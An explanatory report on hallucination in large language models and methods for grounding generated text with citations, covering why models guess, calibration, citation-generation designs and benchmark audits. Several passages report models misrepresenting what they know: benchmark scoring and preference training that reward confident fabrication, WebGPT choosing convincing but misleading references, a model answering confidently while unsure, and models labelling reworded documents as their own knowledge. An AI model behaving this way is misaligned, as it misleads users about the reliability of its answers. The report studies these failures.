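# Using explanations to ground generated text and reduce hallucinations in large language models

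## What does it mean for generated text to be grounded?

In research on language models, grounding means tying a generated statement to a source that supports it. A large language model produces text from statistical patterns in a very large body of writing, and its sentences read just as smoothly whether or not a source supports them. Readers who want to rely on those sentences therefore need something to check them against. Researchers have tried to provide this with explanations of where the text came from: citations in the text, traces from an output back to the material behind it, and readings of the model's internal state as it writes. How much these explanations can establish depends on how a model arrives at an answer.

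### From prompt to answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Starting with the user's prompt, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. If the text so far is "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in", most of the probability may fall on 1932. Researchers usually work with the log-probability, which is the natural logarithm of the probability. A token with a probability of 90 percent has a log-probability of about −0.1, and one with a probability of 1 percent has about −4.6, so a lower value means a less likely token.

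The computation runs through a stack of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers for every token, transforms the lists and passes them on. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Layers also contain attention heads, which move information between tokens. For example, one head might carry a year from a document early in the prompt to the point where the next token will be a date. What each layer does depends on the model's weights, a huge set of numbers fixed during training.

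A model can output the year 1932 for different reasons. It may recall the year from parametric memory, meaning from its weights, without using a document. It may also take the year from the prompt, as in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) describes RAG as a system that first retrieves documents that match the question and then uses them to generate an answer. Or the year may be a plausible guess. When neither the weights nor the prompt contain the fact, the model still assigns a probability to every token, and some year will be more probable than the others. The generated sentence can be identical in all of these cases.

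### Hallucination and confabulation

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the sources in its prompt. A confabulation is a hallucination in which the model fills a gap in its knowledge with an invented detail. The term "confabulation" comes from psychiatry, where it refers to patients filling gaps in their memory with invented events, without intending to deceive anyone.

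The "or" in the first definition joins two kinds of error, and either can occur without the other. Suppose a model summarizes an article about the Sydney Harbour Bridge that never mentions when the bridge opened. If the summary adds that it opened in 1932, the date is correct but the article doesn't support it. If the article gives the wrong year and the summary repeats it, the summary is faithful to its source but factually wrong. A checker who compares summaries only with the article will catch the added date but miss the wrong year.

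Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use a related pair of terms from earlier taxonomies. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the user's prompt. In their example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, though the word in the prompt has only one. Extrinsic hallucinations contradict the training data or external reality, and they include most invented names, dates and titles.

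### Why models guess

The same researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, asked DeepSeek-V3 for their first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Their explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training.

Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns to match the distribution of a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare the generation of text with a task that looks easier: given a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, label each one as valid or not. Any language model can do this job, if one takes its probabilities and labels as valid every statement whose probability exceeds one divided by the number of possible errors. The paper then proves a relation between the two tasks:

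error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their actual share of the text. Both kinds of misclassification lead to generated errors. If a false statement passes the threshold, the model has some real chance of writing it. If a true statement falls below the threshold, the probability it should have had goes to other statements, and mostly to errors when errors far outnumber truths. For birthdays the two subtracted terms are small, because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, and the usual pretraining objective pushes δ towards zero. That leaves the misclassification rate, which has to be high for a birthday that never appeared in the training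 data, because no pattern links a person to a date.

Kalai and colleagues use an estimator from Alan Turing to roughly forecast how often a model will hallucinate. The estimator uses the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, one should expect a freshly pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthday facts. Models seldom miss Einstein's birthday, which appears many times, but are more likely to miss one that appears only in an obituary. The bound assumes error-free training data, so the rate should be higher with real text. It also suggests that documents in the prompt help most with facts that few texts record.

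Theorists disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), a paper on how people judge the reliability of models, reports a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues respond with a trivial counterexample: a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers never hallucinates if it outputs "I don't know" to everything else. Much of the dispute seems to be about whether abstaining counts as hallucinating. Xu and colleagues count any mismatch between the model's output and the true answer, which includes "I don't know". A definition that doesn't count abstention as hallucination is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust an answer. A model that is allowed to abstain can keep its rate of false statements low, but it will leave some questions unanswered.

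Post-training, the second stage, adjusts the pretrained model, often to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because of how developers grade models. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric may still rank such an admission below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

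The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target t in each test's instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1−p) × t/(1−t) points on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so an answer with an 80 percent chance of being right loses 1 point on average, and the model does better to abstain.

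The benchmark review establishes that the incentive exists, but not how much of the problem it causes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to another possible cause, training on human preferences. Annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible fabrication can receive a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. Both explanations could be true, but they require different fixes, because new scoring rules for leaderboards would not change annotators' preferences.

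There is also evidence that models carry some usable signal of their own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions, meaning that answers with a stated probability of 80 percent were right about 80 percent of the time. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. If so, part of the problem is that models don't always express their uncertainty in what they write. Anthropic gives a recent example in the Claude Opus 5 system card (the safety and capability report that accompanies the model). Testers found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model answered confidently but was in fact unsure.

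### How often current models hallucinate

A model's hallucination rate depends on the questions asked and on the denominator used. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is an independent test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for a refusal, which matches the scheme Kalai and colleagues recommend when t is 0.5. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79 percent of questions correct and a net score of 67. These figures imply that it answered about 12 percent of all questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered about 9 percent.

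The company's published "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct. Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest rate, at 4 percent. When they failed to give the right answer, they nearly always declined or answered in part, so the figure does not mean that 4 in 100 of their answers are false. Fable 5.2 has a rate above 50 percent because about 12 of the 21 points it missed were wrong answers. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third, at 8 percent. A low rate is evidence that a model is cautious, but little evidence of how much it knows.

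Developers can get more correct answers from a model by accepting more incorrect ones. On an older version of the question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4 percent of questions and got 67.2 percent right, then a record. But it also attempted 72.6 percent of the questions it did not get right, up from 63.6 percent for Claude Fable 5, and the two models' net scores were level. Anthropic reports a similar result in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without reference material and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers.

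Progress over the past year has still been large. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0, meaning they were wrong almost as often as right. The score of 67 comes from a later question set, from which the company had removed questions that models had already mastered. The questions are deliberately hard, so the 12 percent rate is a poor guide to everyday use. The grading of models also hasn't changed as much as Kalai and colleagues wanted. In the October 2026 version of its broad Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 5 percent of the weight to avoiding hallucination and 10 percent to accuracy on the same questions.

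### Three kinds of explanation

If a system gets some hard questions wrong but answers all of them equally fluently, its user has to work out which answers to doubt. Several kinds of explanation might help, but they address different questions.

A citation shows a reader which document to check a statement against. A trace links the output back to the material that shaped it, either passages in the prompt (context attribution) or documents in the training data (training-data attribution). A reading of internal state looks for signs that the model is inventing an answer rather than recalling one. It examines the model's activations, often with a probe (a small classifier that takes activations as input), or measures how much repeated answers to the same question disagree. This may work even when no document is available.

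These categories overlap somewhat. When a model writes a citation along with its answer, Wallat and colleagues treat the citation as a self-explanation, which is the model's own written account of why it gave that answer. Such an account can be wrong, like any other output.

Researchers grade detectors and citations with a few standard measures. Suppose a model produces 1,000 statements, 100 of them hallucinated, and a detector flags 150 statements, 80 of which are hallucinations. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 80 out of 150, or 53 percent. Its recall, the share of hallucinations it finds, is 80 out of 100, or 80 percent. Its false-positive rate, the share of sound statements it flags, is 70 out of 900, or about 8 percent. Even at this low rate, nearly half of the flags are wrong, because sound statements far outnumber hallucinations. AUC summarizes a detector's performance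 across all possible thresholds. It is the chance that the detector scores a random hallucinated statement above a random sound one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Citation precision is the share of citations whose document supports the statement, and citation recall is the share of statements that have a supporting citation. Both measures depend on how "supports" is defined.

### Attribution to identified sources

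Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google gave the standard definition, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). A statement s meets this standard if the system provides some part P of a body of sources along with it, and a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to P, s".

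The test requires a statement that a reader can interpret without the surrounding conversation. "He was 25 years old" doesn't qualify. "George Harrison was 25 years old" doesn't either, though less obviously, because it doesn't say when. In a conversation about Harrison's first solo album, "He was 25 years old" means "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released", and annotators judge this fuller version. They also interpret it relative to a time, because the truth of a sentence like "Harrison died over 15 years ago" depends on the year.

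Judging whether a source supports a claim can require some reasoning. A paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth as February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports the claim that he was 25, even though it never states his age. It is harder to judge the claim that the whole "Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs for 558 minutes when the source gives only the running times of three films. The annotator has to add them up, know that these three films make up the trilogy, and assume that the claim concerns the theatrical editions. People differ in such background knowledge, so they may disagree about whether a source supports a claim. Even so, trained annotators in the study reached moderate to high agreement on summaries, descriptions of tables and answers to questions.

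Many later studies replace the annotator with software that tests for entailment. One text entails another if a person who accepts the first would have to accept the second. The software makes it practical to check thousands of citations, and entailment is in principle somewhat stricter than the hearer's "according to" test, which leaves room for shared knowledge.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid absolute judgments of factuality. They treat the source as the reference and leave its quality to a separate evaluation. The standard requires P to accompany s, but it does not require that P played any part in producing s.

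### The Sydney Harbour Bridge

An example shows what these two omissions allow. The bridge opened on 19 March 1932. Suppose a user asks a RAG system for the year, and the system answers with a citation to one of three imaginary documents. The archive page gives the correct date. The engineering page describes the steel arch but gives no date. The guidebook mistakenly gives the opening year as 1923, the year work began.

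| Answer | Cited document | Where the year came from | True? | Supported? | Document used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | Archive page | The archive page | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1932 | Archive page | Parametric memory | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1932 | Engineering page | Parametric memory | Yes | No | No |
| 1923 | Guidebook | The guidebook | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows look the same to the user. In both, the answer is right, the link works, and the page contains the date. But in the second row, the model would have written 1932 whatever the archive page contained, and it attached the page afterwards because the page seemed to agree. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. They reserve the term citation faithfulness for citations whose document both supports the statement and influenced its generation. The difference is harmless for a fact this famous, but it would matter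 if the archive had corrected a date that older books get wrong, because a model that writes from memory would repeat the old date even with the page in its prompt.

In the third row, the linked page does not mention 1932. A strict checker would count the statement as a hallucination because the source does not support it, even though the statement is true. A document can also influence an answer without supporting it. Suppose the cited page mentions only that the state premier Jack Lang took part in the opening ceremony. Lang's name in the prompt might make the model more likely to answer 1932, through what its weights encode about when he held office, but a reader still could not learn from the page when the bridge opened. Wallat and colleagues list this as a separate case.

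The answer in the last row passes every test based only on the document and the model. It meets the AIS standard because "According to the guidebook, the bridge opened in 1923" is a correct sentence. A trace would correctly identify the guidebook as the source. A reading of the model's internal state might also find no sign of invention, since the model copied the year from its prompt.

Truth, support and use are therefore separate properties of a cited statement, and evidence for one is at best weak evidence for the others. A reader can check support by reading the cited page. Whether the model used the page depends on its computation, so testing this requires an intervention, such as deleting the archive page or changing its date to 1935, and then running the question again. To discover that the guidebook is wrong, someone has to consult a better source, because neither of these checks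 establishes truth.

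## How do systems attach citations to what they write?

A system can look for evidence before, during or after writing an answer, and the timing limits what its citations can show. When a system cites an archive page for the claim that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, the model can have taken the year from that page only if the page was in the prompt when the model wrote the claim. Even then, the model may not have used it.

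### The first citing systems

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further on examples of one task) to use a text-only browser, making it one of the first language models to cite web pages. The model issued commands to search, follow links and quote passages, and each quote command saved an extract with the page's title and domain. When browsing ended, the model received the question and the saved quotes and wrote its answer. In the bridge example, it would search for the opening date, quote a line from the archive page and then write the year with that line in its prompt.

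To train WebGPT, people supplied about 6,000 demonstrations of browsing and 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. Citations made the comparisons easier, because checking a claim against a quote takes less work than researching it from scratch. But Nakano and colleagues warn that the procedure also rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. In one failure they highlight, WebGPT answered that people can make wishes come true by the power of thought.

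GopherCite, a 2022 system from DeepMind, also learned from human judgments. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes it as linking short snippets to the response as a whole, so the reader has to work out which snippet belongs to which sentence. Later systems cite sentence by sentence, and most rely on prompts or machine-labelled training data because human labels are expensive for long documents.

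### Citing while writing

The simplest current design numbers the documents in the prompt, or their individual sentences, and asks the model to put the matching numbers after each statement. Large models can do this after seeing a single example. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang et al., 2025) reports results on LongBench-Cite, a test of answers and summaries based on long documents. The results are F1 scores, which combine citation precision and recall into one number out of 100. With only a prompt, GPT-4o scored 65.6 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 19.7. Fine-tuning helps small models a great deal. Llama-3.1-8B scored 73.8 after training on citations written by a larger proprietary model.

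Even when a model has numbered documents in its prompt, it writes the citation after the statement. It first writes "The bridge opened in 1932" and then predicts which document number, such as "[1]", fits the finished sentence. This design guarantees only that the model had the documents available as it wrote. With a prompt alone, nothing stops the model from writing "[7]" when there are three documents. Readers have to trust that the cited page supports the statement and that the model used it.

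### Rewarding citations that matter to the answer

Chuang and colleagues tried to bring citation and use closer together. Their method, SelfCite, scores a citation by deleting text from the prompt and measuring how the probability of the statement changes. If the model relied on the cited sentences, deleting them should make the statement less likely. If those sentences are enough by themselves, the statement should stay likely when the prompt contains nothing else from the documents. Adding the two effects gives the reward:

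reward = log p(statement | only the cited text) − log p(statement | everything except the cited text)

Suppose the model gives "The bridge opened in 1932" a probability of 90 percent when it sees only the sentence from the archive page, and 20 percent when it sees everything except that sentence. The reward for citing the sentence is ln 0.9 − ln 0.2, or about 1.5. For the engineering page, which has no date, the probabilities might be 20 percent with only that page and 80 percent with everything else, so the reward is about −1.4.

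The researchers used the reward in two ways. They sampled ten possible citations for each statement and kept the one with the highest reward, which raised the fine-tuned Llama model's score from 73.8 to 77.5. They also trained the model to prefer these better citations to its original ones. After training on 2,000 pairs of documents and questions, the model scored 77.9 without the extra sampling and 79.1 with it. Its answers were about as accurate after training as before (69.8 against 69.6), so only the citations improved.

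The preferred citations in training tended to be slightly longer than the rejected ones, so the model could learn simply to cite more text. To prevent this, the researchers padded the rejected citations with random nearby sentences until the lengths matched. Without this step, training lowered the model's score on one dataset from 64.1 to 60.5.

SelfCite needs no human labels, but its main experiment started from a model trained on machine-labelled citations. When the team replaced those labels with citations derived from deletion tests, the final score was 71.5.

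The reward can be low even for a correct citation. If the model memorized the year in training, the statement may have a probability of 90 percent with the archive page and 85 percent without it. The reward is then only 0.06, barely better than a wrong citation would get. The reward is also low when two documents give the year, because deleting one leaves the other. And because the reward measures influence rather than support, the page that only mentions Jack Lang could earn a high one. LongBench-Cite uses GPT-4o to judge support, so the higher scores suggest that text a model relies on usually supports its statement too, but they don't guarantee it in any one case.

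### Pointers to exact passages

Developers can rule out invented sources by letting software handle the references. Anthropic's *Citations* feature, launched in January 2025, splits the user's documents into sentences, though Anthropic explains that developers can supply their own chunks instead. The model writes its citations in a fixed format, and the software turns them into locations and copies the cited text from the documents. Anthropic can therefore guarantee that every citation points to a real place in a document the user provided.

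The quoted words are real too, since the model does not have to retype them, but this does not guarantee that they support the model's claim. If the engineering page said "Work on the bridge began in 1923", a model could misread it, write that the bridge opened in 1923 and attach a valid pointer to that sentence. It could also take the year from memory, a general risk with RAG that Willison points out in *Anthropic's new Citations API* (2025).

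The size of the chunks also determines how much text a reader has to check. When Chuang and colleagues tested the feature on Chinese documents, it failed to split the text properly and cited passages of about 800 tokens. After they split the text themselves, the feature scored 81.3 on LongBench-Cite, slightly above SelfCite, which uses a much smaller model.

### Selecting the evidence first

Slobodkin and colleagues reverse the usual order, so that the system commits to its evidence before it writes. Their method has three steps:

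1. The model copies relevant passages out of the documents. The software discards any passage that it cannot find there word for word.
2. The model groups the passages, one group for each planned sentence, and puts the groups in order.
3. The model writes each sentence from its group, with the earlier sentences in view so that the text flows. The passages in the group become the sentence's citations.

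For the bridge, the model might select "opened on 19 March 1932" from the archive page and a phrase about the steel arch from the engineering page. It would then write "The bridge, a steel arch, opened in 1932" and cite both pages.

Slobodkin and colleagues compared a version that combined the last two steps with a model that cited whole documents as it wrote. The combined version cited short passages, which cut the time annotators took to check a summary from 47 seconds to 22, and an answer to a question from 59 seconds to 35. Annotators found 94 percent of the sentences in its answers fully supported, compared with 88 percent for the other model, but only 80 percent of the sentences in its summaries, compared with 89 percent.

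Many of the failures came from text outside the selected passages. Of 109 sentences that annotators judged unsupported, about 42 percent had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as the selected passage or in the next one. The model could still see this text because the software marks the selected passages inside their documents instead of cutting them out. The method therefore guarantees that the quotes are genuine and that the system chose them before writing, but not that the model used nothing else. If the first step selects the guidebook's wrong date, the answer will probably repeat it. The method is also slower because it calls the model several times.

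### Answering first and searching afterwards

A system can also let the model answer from memory and then search for a source to cite. The model writes "1932", a search engine finds the archive page, and the software attaches the link. This works with any model and any text, including text that is already published. But the page cannot have influenced the statement, so even a perfect match is what Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. An entailment check gives the reader some assurance that the page supports the statement. Without one, the link may only show that the page covers a similar topic.

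Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, also changed the answer to fit the evidence. Their system prompted PaLM, a Google language model, to write questions about a finished passage, and searched the web for each one. PaLM then checked whether the passage and the best snippet for each question gave the same answer. If they disagreed, PaLM made the smallest edit that would make the passage agree with the snippet. The system returned the revised text with up to five snippets as evidence.

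Questions work better as search queries than the original statements, because searching for a statement tends to find pages that repeat it. In one of the paper's examples, a model wrote that California produces the most peaches. A search for that sentence found an article making the same claim, while a search for "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article that named South Carolina. Similarly, a search for "the bridge opened in 1923" might find the guidebook, while "When did the bridge open?" has a better chance of finding the archive page.

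RARR raised the share of fully supported sentences in PaLM's answers to factual questions from 35 to 43 percent and preserved the intent of 90 percent of the passages. A system can also raise this share by writing less. An earlier editing system reached 48 percent but preserved the intent of only 16 percent of the passages, often because it reduced a whole passage to one sentence.

The edits could also introduce errors. RARR changed a correct statement that a television series had aired on NBC because it found a page advertising reruns on another channel, MeTV. If the search returned the guidebook, RARR could change a correct 1932 to 1923 in the same way. It also tended to keep claims for which it had found no evidence. Evidence shapes the text when RARR edits a statement, which ordinary searching after writing cannot achieve, but an unchanged statement shows at most that it agrees with the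 evidence. Newer methods have adopted this approach, and *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) uses RARR as a baseline.

### Is it better to cite during or after writing?

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares the coverage and correctness of the two approaches on four datasets, using Llama-3.1-8B for nearly all the methods. Coverage is the share of the reference citations that appear in the response. Correctness combines citation precision and recall, so it falls when a system adds wrong citations. The table gives the results for the most advanced method of each type, in percent.

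| Dataset | Task | Coverage, during | Coverage, after | Correctness, during | Correctness, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | Questions with short documents | 37 | 75 | 21 | 42 |
| LongBench-Cite | Questions with long documents | 65 | 78 | 12 | 12 |
| REASONS | Sentences from scientific papers | 97 | 99 | 27 | 26 |
| FEVER | Checking factual claims | 27 | 74 | 94 | 75 |

On FEVER, Saxena and colleagues found that citing after writing covered more sources, while citing during writing was more precise. They describe this trade-off as consistent, but it is clear in their results only on that dataset. On ALCE, citing afterwards was better on both measures, and on the other two datasets correctness was about equal. They recommend citing afterwards for high-stakes work and citing during writing for strict claim verification. The FEVER result fits the second recommendation but comes from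 only one dataset.

The methods compared also differ in more than timing. The advanced method for citing afterwards retrieves evidence and verifies its citations in several rounds, while its counterpart for citing during writing asks the model to reason step by step, so some of the gap on ALCE may come from the extra checking. Retrieval mattered at least as much as timing. On FEVER, adding retrieval raised the correctness of citations made during writing from 27 to 77 percent.

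### When models cite too little

A model can also give the right answer but cite only part of the evidence for it. Suppose the question is who was premier of New South Wales when the bridge opened. The archive page gives the opening date, and a list of premiers shows that Jack Lang held office from November 1930 to May 1932. A reader needs both sources to confirm the answer, but a model may cite only the list because it contains Lang's name.

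In *Citation Failure in LLMs*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) tested models on questions with known answers and known evidence, and scored citations only where the model had answered correctly. This separates poor citation from poor answering and avoids relying on another model to judge whether the cited sources support the answer.

In a test of 18 models, nearly all those with at least 3 billion parameters (weights) cited the right document more than 95 percent of the time when one document was enough to answer the question. On questions that required a chain of two to four documents, the strongest model, GPT-5.2, cited 87 percent of the necessary documents, and Llama-3.3-70B cited 49 percent. Most models cited too few documents, usually finding the one that contained the answer but missing the ones that led to it.

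Some of the missing links can be recovered. Buchmann and Gurevych combined the model's own citations with measures of how strongly its attention heads drew on each document and how well each document matched in a search. Averaged over all their datasets, this improved the scores of all six models by at least 5 percent. Attention helped most with documents that contain the answer, and search helped with the earlier links because it could also use the wording of the question. A combined system may still miss evidence, so an answer could be right even if a reader can't confirm it from the citations.

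### Citing the model's own knowledge

All of these designs have trouble when the answer is in the model's parameters but not in the documents. They can refuse to answer, leave the statement uncited or attach a page that doesn't support it. *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (Shen, Zhou et al., 2025) proposes a separate kind of citation for this parametric knowledge. Under its scheme, RAEL, the model first reviews the documents and its own parametric knowledge. It then lists references, each either an extract from a document or a statement from memory with a confidence score, and writes an answer that cites them. If no document said when a bridge opened, the answer "1932" could cite the model's own statement "The bridge opened in March 1932 (confidence: 0.8)".

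To teach a model realistic confidence scores, the researchers had it write several passages from memory about each question. The target score was the share of passages that contained the correct answer, so if four out of five did, the target was 0.8.

On questions that the model could answer from its own knowledge but not from the documents, this training raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 49 percent with a prompt alone to 62 percent. The average gap between its stated confidence and how often its references were correct narrowed from 13 to 11 percentage points. In that test, 73 percent of the statements with an internal reference followed from it. Such a match shows only that the model is consistent, because the model generated the reference too. Readers have no outside source to check, so they have to rely on the confidence score, which is useful only to the extent that it is calibrated.

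The label "internal" can also be wrong. Shen and colleagues looked at questions that the model could answer only with the documents. With prompting, about 14 percent of the smaller model's internal references still contained the answer, which suggests that it had reworded a document and labelled the result as its own knowledge. Training cut this to 5 percent in the smaller model, but only from 11.1 to 10.5 percent in the 70-billion-parameter version. Shen and colleagues chose not to penalize the behavior, because a well-written paraphrase may help the user. But it also hides the source, so a user who sees "1923" labelled as the model's own knowledge has no reason to check the guidebook.

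## How often are citations right, and do readers check them?

Software that copies quotations out of a document can guarantee that the quoted words exist. Many chatbots and AI search engines don't guarantee this, and even a genuine quotation may not support the sentence it follows, so researchers have to measure how often citations are right. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for what the reader plans to do with the answer. A list of links often establishes only whether the sources exist, and sometimes it doesn't establish that either.

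### Scoring a short answer

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, define citation recall and citation precision. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations, taken together, fully support. Liu and colleagues count every sentence about the outside world as a statement that needs a citation, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what seems obvious to one reader may not to another. They exclude only remarks about the system itself and questions to the user. Annotators judge support with Rashkin and colleagues' "according to" test.

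Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement. A citation counts if its page supports the whole statement. It also counts if its page supports part of the statement, the other cited pages support the rest, and no single cited page supports all of it. With this second rule, a system doesn't lose points for combining sources.

Suppose a system answers a question about the Sydney Harbour Bridge with four statements and five citations.

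| Statement | Cited pages | What the pages contain | Full support? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932. | Archive page, engineering page | Only the archive page gives the date | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Jack Lang was premier at the time. | Archive page, list of premiers | One gives the opening date, the other Lang's term | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Its steel arch spans 503 metres. | Engineering page | A description of the steel arch, but no length | No | 0 of 1 |
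| It carries trains as well as cars. | None | | No | |

Two of the four statements have full support, so citation recall is 50 percent. Three of the five citations count, so citation precision is 60 percent. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 55 percent. All four statements are true, but that doesn't affect these scores.

A system can raise one score while lowering the other. If this one deleted every citation except the first, its precision would rise to 100 percent and its recall would fall to 25 percent. If it cited every page on the web after each sentence, recall would be high and precision close to zero.

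### The 2023 baseline

Liu and colleagues applied these rules to four AI search engines in February and March 2023. They asked each one 1,450 questions, ranging from ordinary Google searches to essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four trained annotators judged the answers. Citation recall averaged 51.5 percent across the four systems, and citation precision averaged 74.5 percent. The annotators also rated how helpful each answer seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5.

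| System | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7 | 72.7 | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 | 4.62 |

YouChat cited so little that it greatly lowered the average recall. The other three averaged 65 percent, so about a third of their statements still lacked full support.

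The system with the most accurate citations seemed the least useful, and the one with the least accurate citations seemed the most useful. Four systems are too few to establish a rule, but Liu and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Bing Chat often copied or closely paraphrased the pages it cited, which nearly always support the copied text but may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied passages about biological evolution. A system that copies less from its sources can write a more relevant answer, but a reader who judges the answer by how helpful it seems cannot tell that its citations are less accurate.

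Recall also depended on the question. It was 63 percent when Wikipedia contained a short answer and 44 percent for the essay questions, which no single web page is likely to answer. The researchers suspect that the model still writes an answer when a search finds nothing directly relevant.

### Automatic scoring

Annotators in that audit needed about four minutes per answer, so the audit is slow to repeat for every new system. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, built a benchmark called ALCE that uses an entailment model instead of annotators. ALCE has 3,000 questions from three datasets, and systems must answer them from collections of 100-word passages.

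To compute recall, the software joins the passages cited for a statement and uses the entailment model to check whether they entail it. To compute precision, it looks for citations that add no support. A citation fails if its passage doesn't entail the statement by itself but the other cited passages together do. In the bridge answer, the engineering page fails this test as a source for the opening date. If a statement lacks full support, all of its citations fail. ALCE would therefore give the bridge answer the same scores as a human following the rules of Liu and colleagues, if the entailment model made no mistakes.

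On ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT had a citation recall of 74 percent and a citation precision of 73 percent when its prompt included five passages. When it answered from memory and software then attached the best-matching passage to each statement, both scores fell to 27 percent, although the answers were nearly as accurate. The multi-round method that Saxena and colleagues tested was much better at adding citations after the answer was written. On ELI5, a set of open-ended questions from Reddit, about half of the text from ChatGPT and GPT-4 was not fully supported by its citations.

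A system can get almost perfect citation scores on ALCE by copying the top search result and citing it, so Gao, Yen and colleagues also score fluency and correctness, which exposes this copying. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, found that nine other studies had reused ALCE, more than for any other benchmark of its kind. Most benchmarks in the survey had not been reused, so scores from different papers are often hard to compare.

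### Do the cited works exist?

The systems in these tests had real documents to cite. A model that writes references from parametric memory can also invent the document itself, usually with a believable title, authors and journal.

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (March 2026), Naser audited citations from ten small and mid-sized models made by six developers. The models had no access to a search engine. Naser asked them for papers on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, then used software to search for the resulting 69,557 citations in three scholarly databases. The share that the software could not confirm ranged from 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5.

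These rates depend heavily on how closely a title has to match. The software scored each citation out of 100 for how closely it matched a database record, and confirmed those that scored 80 or above. But 58 percent of the unconfirmed citations scored between 65 and 79. Naser had another model search the web for 75 citations in this range, and it found that 71 were real. Lowering the threshold to 65 reduces the rates to between 9 and 24 percent, and the average over all citations from 42 to 17 percent. Many of the references counted as hallucinated at the threshold of 80 are probably real papers with a garbled title or a wrong year. These errors are still a nuisance, but readers can usually correct them with a search.

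Models did worse when Naser asked for recent papers than for classic ones. The unconfirmed share was 74 percent for recent papers and 55 percent for classics. This fits the account that Kalai and colleagues give of rare facts, since many texts mention a classic paper and few mention a new one. (Both figures exceed the overall average, probably because that average includes prompts that gave the model a list of papers to choose from.)

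Naser also reports that the models produced no formal citations in 3,030 responses to a control prompt, and concludes that the request for citations causes the fabrication. The control can't show this, because its prompt told the models to explain the topic without citing any papers, authors or references. The result mainly shows that the models followed that instruction. A fairer control would have asked about the topic without mentioning citations.

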